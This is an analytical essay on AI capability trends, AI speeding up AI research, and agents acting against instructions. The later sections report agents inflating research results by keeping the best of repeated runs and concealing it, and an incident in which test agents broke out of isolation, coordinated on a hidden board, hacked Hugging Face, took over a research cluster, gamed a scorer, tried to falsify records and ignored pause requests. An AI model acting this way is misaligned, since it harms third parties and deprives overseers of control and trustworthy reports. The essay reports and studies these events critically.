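A program can check a proof but not an explanation. In both cases, the same kind of AI system was also better than any human at proving the result but worse than a competent graduate student at explaining it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very hard to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Claude's account of the Riemann proof in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided that it was too unreadable to publish.

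That comparison is only suggestive. The companies were racing each other to a result and had little reason to write readable prose, and a hard proof may have no short explanation. It is also unclear how original the work is. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis combined many familiar ideas, but that the November proof appeared to use completely different ingredients. Many mathematicians had assumed that proving the hypothesis would require new theory. If they find new concepts in the 17 million lines, that will be evidence of a skill that no checker rewards directly.

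There are decent reasons to expect some of the progress in mathematics to carry over to other work. Trying an approach, noticing that it has failed and going back are useful habits in any field, and a model can practise them on mathematics. Companies can also make more work checkable by writing detailed marking guides or building simulated workplaces. METR's ratings of the evaluations that models design have also improved, though from a low base. Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Present evidence favours an outcome between the two, with judgment improving along with mathematics but much more slowly. One reason the question matters so much is that AI research is itself partly checkable.

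### A test of novelty

A model may solve a problem from memory, since it has read more than any person could. The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to rule this out, using problems that no one has seen before and people find fairly easy. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treated anything under 5% as noise. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol was above 90%, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%.

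ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small games that come without instructions or a stated goal. It also measures efficiency. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level as

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, where the human is the second best of ten first-time players. An agent that wins but takes ten times as many actions as that player gets 1%. Low scores therefore don't distinguish an agent that never wins from one that wins very clumsily.

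The early agents mostly did not win. The foundation studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes what it found. In one game, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one button rotated a bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined these findings to infer that it had to aim the bucket before pouring. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about keys as the arcade game *Breakout* and wasted its moves as a result. A reader in the spring could reasonably have concluded that language models lacked something basic.

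| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup keeps the model's internal working from one move to the next, which is closer to how a person plays. ARC Prize verified the figures in that column except for the 38.3%, which is OpenAI's own. Mowshowitz quoted the foundation's figure of 70.3%. Software accounts for a gap of about 30 points in November, but the rise within the standard column came from the models.

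ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It did this by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and using them to plan. This weakens the case for a new design. Marcus has said that AI needs explicit symbols, and LeCun has said that it needs a model of its surroundings. Astra built both for itself, at least for small games on a grid.

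It is unclear how far this extends beyond such games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully built tests become easier once companies train on material aimed at them, and a company could generate thousands of similar games. Skill at one test of novelty also doesn't guarantee skill at the next. The ARC Prize results list a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra, which almost completed the games, was still unreliable at the household errands in ShellBench. A game shows the player when a level is won, while an agent working from an inbox gets no sign that there is a child to collect from school.

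### The record of predictions

Sceptics have often been wrong about what AI would be able to do. Superforecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and AI specialists in the same tournament gave it 8.6%. One miss proves little, since events with a true chance of 2.3% happen about once in 43 times. But superforecasters later gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem, besides Navier–Stokes, by the end of 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof.

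LeCun said in January 2022 that no model trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could explain this by the end of that year. Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a few months before the largest boom in the field's history. The essay has held up better than its title because his main complaints were about unreliability and fabricated answers, and both problems remain.

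Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", from August 2021, is the best-known successful forecast on the other side. More than a year before ChatGPT, it described popular chatbots, enormous spending on larger models and an age of AI assistants beginning in 2026. Williams, who is no enthusiast, thinks it held up surprisingly well. It did badly on politics, predicting that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate territories.

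Other enthusiasts made predictions that were too early. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That September, AI was writing far less than that across the software industry.

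Sceptics have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests and problems with definite answers, while enthusiasts have mostly expected new capabilities to change jobs and industries too soon. This pattern is rough, because people choose which old forecasts to quote, but it matches the difference between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work closely enough to take seriously.

### Fast and slow limitations

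The limitations that disappeared fastest were on tasks that a machine could grade and where someone was trying hard to raise the score. One failure on such a task looked fundamental in spring 2026 and was gone by September. For tasks of this kind, the fact that AI fails now is weak evidence that it will still fail over the next two years, even when someone can describe exactly how the models go wrong.

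Confident guessing, inconsistency between runs and poor judgment in open-ended work have lasted through several generations of models. Guessing is probably the easiest to reduce, since Google has already reduced it and Kalai and colleagues have described the incentives behind it. Nobody has explained as clearly how to train judgment for work where experts disagree about the right answer or don't learn it for years. The mathematical results alone don't justify a forecast that agents will master such work as quickly as they mastered ARC-AGI-3.

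Learning on the job may be the hardest ability to add, if Sutton is right that it requires a new design. But needing a new idea doesn't necessarily mean a long wait. Reasoning models were a new idea when OpenAI released the first in September 2024, and within two years their successors had solved a Millennium problem.

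## Whether AI can speed up its own development

AI research is an unusual job for an AI to learn because a system that does it well can help build a better researcher, which can then find the next improvement sooner. I. J. Good described this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, in 1965, and AI companies have begun to measure how far along they are.

A company can make its models more capable with more computing power or better software. More computing power requires chips, buildings and electricity, which take years to supply. Better software includes better training methods, training data and code for running the models. If a new method produces an equally good model with half the computation, the company can use its existing chips to train a stronger model or run more agents. If agents kept finding such methods, this cycle of improvement could repeat many times before anyone finished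 a new data centre.

Predictions of sudden superintelligence depend heavily on AI speeding up its own development. If METR's trend continued at a constant rate, agents would be able to complete year-long software tasks some time between late 2027 and 2030, but would still be far from outperforming everyone at everything. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after a superhuman coder because the progress multiplier rises from 3 to about 50 during 2027. Without that rise, society would have years of warning.

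Leading developers take the possibility seriously. A joint statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warns of a real risk that AI capabilities will advance faster than people can understand or control them. Its signatories include the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

AI's role in its own development can matter long before the process runs without people. A company whose researchers work twice as fast with AI gets dangerous capabilities sooner, even if people still make every important decision. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking this.

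### Agents as researchers

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave agents a complete research project. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips, no internet access, and instructions to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

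On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If a method does nothing and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about one and a half points above the average by luck alone. The agents' working shows they knew that keeping the best run would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and Sol didn't mention them at all, so a person had to check everything. An agent that reports its failures as successes can slow a research team down.

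Two newer models had an easier task because they had probably met the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, which suggests that the agents had trouble implementing good ideas as well as coming up with them.

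This is a hard test, and it covers only one invention. The human paper is also a published success, and many human attempts to beat a strong method fail and go unreported. The results are good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 couldn't produce a valuable new method on demand. They are weaker evidence of how those agents compare with an ordinary researcher.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tests a wider range of research skills. The team gave agents two questions that people had already investigated in unpublished work, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the team, part of a Princeton project called CRUX, also recorded its predictions before the runs.

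The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. A second model in a different harness failed in the same ways. The sample is only two questions, and reviewers who have spent months on a problem may be hard to impress with a different approach. Still, the agents' good engineering and poor research are consistent with Epoch AI's results.

Engineering alone can produce large gains when progress has a clear measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Human entrants cut the time from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under three minutes a year later, a fifteenfold gain without extra hardware. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, by researchers at Meta, found that AI agents struggled to reproduce the contest's past records, even with detailed hints.

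Prime Intellect, an AI company, later tested newer models on research with similarly quick feedback, where an agent can keep improving on its best result. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques behind the best results all resembled published ones.

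Agents can also apply known methods to useful work. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague request. Much of a company's research consists of jobs like this, so an agent that never has an original idea could still speed up the whole company.

### Research taste

The best evidence that agents are becoming good at research comes from a test of how they choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so the test measured how well each participant designed them and drew conclusions from the results. There were 24 experts, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt was the standard. A model that reaches the same score with half the computing power has twice the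 expert's "taste".

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much computing power as the best expert attempts. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The 95% interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months. Over a year, that could mean a gain of fivefold to more than a hundredfold, so the trend is a poor basis for a forecast.

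TasteVal's participants didn't have to choose what to study. Anthropic tested that ability with a separate benchmark called TASTE, in which a model is given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from luck.

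Models therefore seem to be much better at investigating a given problem than at recognising a promising one. The comparison is imperfect, because TASTE used an older model and measures agreement with people's opinions, which may be wrong. But the difference matches the earlier pattern that models improve fastest where someone can check the result.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these tests isolate part of the research process. METR studied a whole company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on models, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access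 to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so the company made about two years of progress in one. The result depends considerably on how METR does the analysis, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) set out:

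| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

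METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the recent rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Mowshowitz, commenting on the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that account hard to defend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October.

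METR is confident that the faster pace didn't come from faster growth in training computation. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times its old level. METR calls the 80% estimate highly uncertain, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved over the same year without Claude.

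The assessment also implies that research methods have improved even faster than the models. Suppose growing computing power produced half of Anthropic's earlier progress and better methods produced the other half. If computing power kept contributing at its old pace, progress from methods would have to triple for total progress to double. This difference matters when comparing METR's figure with *AI 2027*, whose multiplier covers only methods. The scenario put that multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic may be slightly ahead of it.

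### Self-reports and redactions

Anthropic's staff give a much higher figure. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's models are far better, but that doesn't make people better at judging their own speed.

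Most of the gains came from people using AI as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" there. This is consistent with the tests of agents doing research. It also makes the doubled pace more striking, because Anthropic achieved it before automating its hardest work.

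The public can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

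His reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself found ambiguous. METR changed its view of the obstacles to further progress several times during the eleven weeks. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The assessment is the best evidence available on whether AI is speeding up AI research. It is strong enough to make zero acceleration unlikely, but not to determine whether the true factor is 1.3 or 3.

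### Anthropic's threshold

Whether AI makes Anthropic's research slightly less or slightly more than twice as fast matters because the company's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In it, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

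METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* noted.

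On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. The policy applies if the company either observes the required acceleration or expects it, and Anthropic said it was relying on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress. The announcement is therefore a forecast by people with access to the unpublished evidence, and it doesn't confirm that AI has already doubled the pace of research.

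### Bottlenecks

If staff really are 12 times as productive, one might expect the company to move 12 times as fast. A simple calculation shows why it doesn't. Suppose that half the work on a new model takes 50 days and AI makes it 12 times faster, while the other half still takes 50 days. The total falls from 100 days to just over 54, so the project goes about 1.85 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the whole speeds up by

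1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The slow part soon dominates:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up, AI 12 times faster | Overall speed-up, AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 20 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 100 |

The first row is close to METR's estimate only because it assumes 50%, a figure nobody has measured. Anthropic put the share of its research that Claude "led" in August at 26%. If that work had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the company's research would have gone only 1.35 times faster. Most of a doubling would therefore have to come from help with work that people still led, as Anthropic's staff told METR.

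The table can support either side. Sceptics can point to the top row, where even infinitely fast AI only doubles the pace. But the last column rises steeply near the bottom, where automating the final few per cent of the work adds more speed than all the automation before it. A company could speed up modestly for years, then very quickly once the remaining tasks no longer needed people.

Real researchers also adapt to a bottleneck by doing more of whatever work becomes easier, to save on the rest. A programmer who can produce code with almost no effort might test ten designs instead of spending a week deciding which one to build. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, extra code is useless without more of everything else, and as σ rises, code can more easily make up for a shortage of other inputs.

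This makes figures on output hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day as before, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa showed that two different situations would fit the figure. If σ is below about 0.5, coding must have become at least 23 times faster, with other work limiting the engineers' output. If σ is higher, coding may have sped up much less, with engineers choosing to write far more code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusions about Anthropic, and counting lines of code can't show who is right.

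### Returns to research

Bottlenecks limit how much a given level of automation speeds up research. Whether research then keeps getting faster depends on how hard each new improvement is to find. Researchers often describe this with r, the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability here means something measurable, such as how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort would quadruple capability.

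Suppose that AI does all the research and that its effort grows in proportion to its capability. Each doubling of capability then doubles the speed at which research effort accumulates. But the next doubling of capability also needs more research than the last, because reaching it requires the total to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time needed for each doubling is therefore the previous time multiplied by

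2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

For r = 2, this is 0.707. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 4.2, the third takes 3, and the times keep shrinking. Added together, infinitely many doublings take only

6 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 20.5 months

For r = 0.5, the multiplier is 2, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before: 6, 12, 24 and then 48 months. Progress slows even though AI is improving itself the whole time.

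| r | Time for each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 24 months | 38 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 15.5 years | 512 years |

An intelligence explosion in this model therefore requires r to be above 1. Capability can't actually become infinite after 20.5 months. As software approaches the best that the hardware allows, r must fall below 1, and we can't tell from the model how much software can improve before that happens.

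The calculation also assumes that better AI brings proportionally more research effort. If effort doubles k times each time capability doubles, the multiplier becomes 2^(1/r − k). At r = 2 and k = 0.5, the multiplier is exactly 1, and growth is steadily exponential instead of explosive. A shortage of computing power for experiments would lower k, so the arguments about bottlenecks and returns can't be settled separately.

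### Diminishing returns

In the autumn of 2026 Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argued against expecting a runaway acceleration, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI research to speed up. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has done the most detailed work on the case for a "software intelligence explosion", in which progress accelerates without new chips.

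Naam has doubted the self-improvement loop since at least 2014, when he argued that designing a better mind probably gets harder faster than the designer gets smarter. One of his examples was Intel, whose tens of thousands of engineers used computers to design better computers without producing an intelligence explosion.

Chips are a good example of ideas becoming harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated that by 2014 it took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s to keep chips improving at the same rate. But r was still high, at about 5, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over those four decades while research effort doubled just over four times. Progress didn't explode, because a better chip added very little to the industry's research effort, which means k was close to zero.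 AI that could do the engineers' thinking would raise k, so the history of chips is weak evidence against the loop.

In their 2025 study *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central estimate of 1.2 for the value of r for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the top of that range, all the doublings in the simple model would be over in about 15 months, while at the bottom each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the one before. The central estimate is only just above the threshold for accelerating growth, so a small error in measuring past research effort could reverse the conclusion that growth would accelerate.

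METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled is not enough to determine r either. Anthropic's staff and computing power changed during the year, and part of the speed-up may be a one-time gain from adopting good coding agents, which would occur whatever the value of r.

### Computing power for experiments

The sceptics' best argument is that ideas need testing. A million copies of a brilliant researcher would soon run out of chips on which to try their ideas, and might spend most of their time waiting. If thinking and experiments begin equally important and the supply of experiments is fixed, unlimited thinking can speed research up by at most

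2^(σ/(1 − σ))

when σ is below 1. That is a factor of 2 at σ = 0.5, 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9, and there is no limit once σ reaches 1. Estimates of σ would have to be very precise to be of much use in a forecast.

In 2025 *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Cheryl Wu and Parker Whitfill, used the records of four AI companies to estimate σ, a measure of how easily research labor can substitute for computing power. When they counted computing power in the ordinary way, σ was about 2.6, which would mean no bottleneck. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, σ was about zero, which would mean a severe bottleneck. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and data from four companies over about a decade provide little evidence about that.

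Davidson argues that better researchers would get more from the same chips by running smaller experiments, stopping failures early and avoiding tests with predictable results. TasteVal offers some support, since a model that needs 2.3 times less computation to reach the same finding has the same effect as 2.3 times as many chips. But its problems had to be small enough for outside researchers to afford, and some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. Only the AI companies can test whether the skill carries over to larger experiments.

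METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic and found no significant evidence that a shortage of experiments, training computation, data or new ideas would block further progress over the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident in this. Anthropic removed METR's detailed analysis of the bottlenecks from the assessment.

Training time sets another limit. If the best new model takes three months to train, an improvement that agents find in an afternoon can't benefit those agents until the next model is ready. Companies can shorten the delay by updating an existing model instead of starting again, and Anthropic's three internal models from July to October suggest the wait is already short. But the formula's later doublings, which take days or hours, would need a way of improving models that nobody has shown.

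### How large a speed-up to expect

Research judgement affects all of these arguments. Without it, agents would use scarce chips on bad ideas, and people would still have to choose projects and check the results. Test results are mixed on how close models are to having this judgement. Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than experts did on predefined problems, but slightly older models failed to invent a useful method, wrote papers that experts rejected, and could barely predict which projects experienced researchers would prefer. A company can get a large speed-up from models that are only good at choosing experiments, but it needs the other abilities to remove people from the process.

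Forethought's Davidson and Houlden estimated what would happen once AI could fully replace human AI researchers, a stage that Anthropic had not reached in October 2026. They gave about a 60% chance that better software would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress in one would be faster than any rate METR measured at Anthropic, but far slower than the fiftyfold multiplier in *AI 2027*.

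## What agents acting against instructions show

AI threatens human control only if it acts against people's wishes or if someone directs it to, however capable it becomes. A system that sped up research fiftyfold would still be a tool if it did what its owners asked and stopped when they told it to. Evidence that agents disobey used to come mainly from theory and staged tests, but developers now report cases on their own networks. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded its permissions and tried to hide something.

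### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, an idea called instrumental convergence. An agent trying to win chess tournaments and an agent trying to cure malaria would both do better with more computing power, money and information, and neither can finish if someone turns it off. The argument holds only if the system pursues its goal consistently, looks far enough ahead to value resources it doesn't need yet, and has no other goal, such as obeying its owner, that outweighs the first. The system doesn't have to hate people or want power for its own sake.

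Cheating alone doesn't confirm the theory, just as looking up exam answers doesn't show that a student is seeking power. An agent would provide stronger evidence if it collected access it didn't immediately need, kept that access after the task ended, or hid its actions from the people in charge.

The other, more ordinary explanation is that software has always done unwanted things when people specified the wrong goal or gave it access it didn't need, and developers have now trained agents not to give up. Mowshowitz describes an OpenAI model, trained to work alone for very long periods, whose persistence led it to try to get out of its test environment.

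### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents could take part, but people could watch. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records that the site's homepage eventually listed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. The agents often wrote about their tasks and "my human", and some observers saw the beginnings of a machine society. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) called it the largest lasting agent-only society known.

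Closer study found that people were behind much of this behavior. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), the agents' owners wrote files that set out what each agent believed, how it talked and when it posted, so the agents worked more like programmable characters than independent actors. People also got past the checks meant to keep humans out, and flooded the site with spam and with hidden instructions aimed at other people's agents.

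*Form Without Function* (2026) found that the agents rarely argued or returned one another's attention, and that votes carried little information. Firm limits in the platform's instructions changed the agents' behaviour overnight, while gentler guidance had almost no effect. The homepage also listed about 1.5 million posts, so more than a million of the registered agents can never have written one.

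Most of the agents on Moltbook were doing what their owners had set them up to do, so it isn't evidence of disobedience. It is also poor evidence that agents form societies of their own accord, and a better example of people directing agents to cause harm. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) left open whether any social behaviour among agents might look quite unlike human conversation. Five months later, agents that shared a practical problem organised themselves on a message board that nobody had built for them.

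### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages and reach the internet |
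| 4–8 July | Their activity crashes an internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages; agents set up a new board |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed login details, break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation; agents gain full control of one of its research clusters |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

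OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported. People initially believed that one or two agents had taken part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

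The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test would be scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they got each answer, so they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks.

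### Evidence for both readings

Parts of the attack do resemble a pursuit of power. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials, access and information that might help the group. Some ruined their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined the attack, although the agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained successful small trials of this.

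However, poor specification seems to have triggered the incident. OpenAI's models had never before solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be beaten by the permitted route, though they didn't intend this. OpenAI had given agents impossible tasks and budgets large enough to keep some running for days, after training that had made them reluctant to stop. It had also left out safeguards it uses in its public products. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

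The agents also lacked the discipline expected of a group with a plan. They blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the inquiry, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Nearly all their efforts at concealment were aimed at the scoring program.

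The two readings are largely compatible. Impossible tasks explain why the agents began to cheat, and instrumental convergence explains why so many of them then went after access that was useful for almost anything. Pursuing a high score on a badly designed test is enough to produce this behaviour under the theory, which doesn't require a malicious goal. But the readings lead to different predictions. If the problem is careless setup, better tasks and tighter access should largely end it, whereas if it comes from training agents to pursue goals persistently, new versions will keep appearing as agents become more capable. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the investigators don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents, and to that extent they lean towards the second view.

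The inquiry also weakens Brian Jackson's reassurance in July that the agent had set no goals of its own and that OpenAI could still shut it down. Agents set goals for one another, and OpenAI could stop them only after noticing them. One of its teams had seen activity on a message board in late May, but the people who later handled the outage did not learn that it was significant.

OpenAI set the inquiry's terms, which left several important questions open. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that the inquiry covered little more than the week of the attack, although the agents had been active for two months. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and their remit didn't include how training had produced the behaviour. So they can't say whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

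### OpenAI's later disclosures

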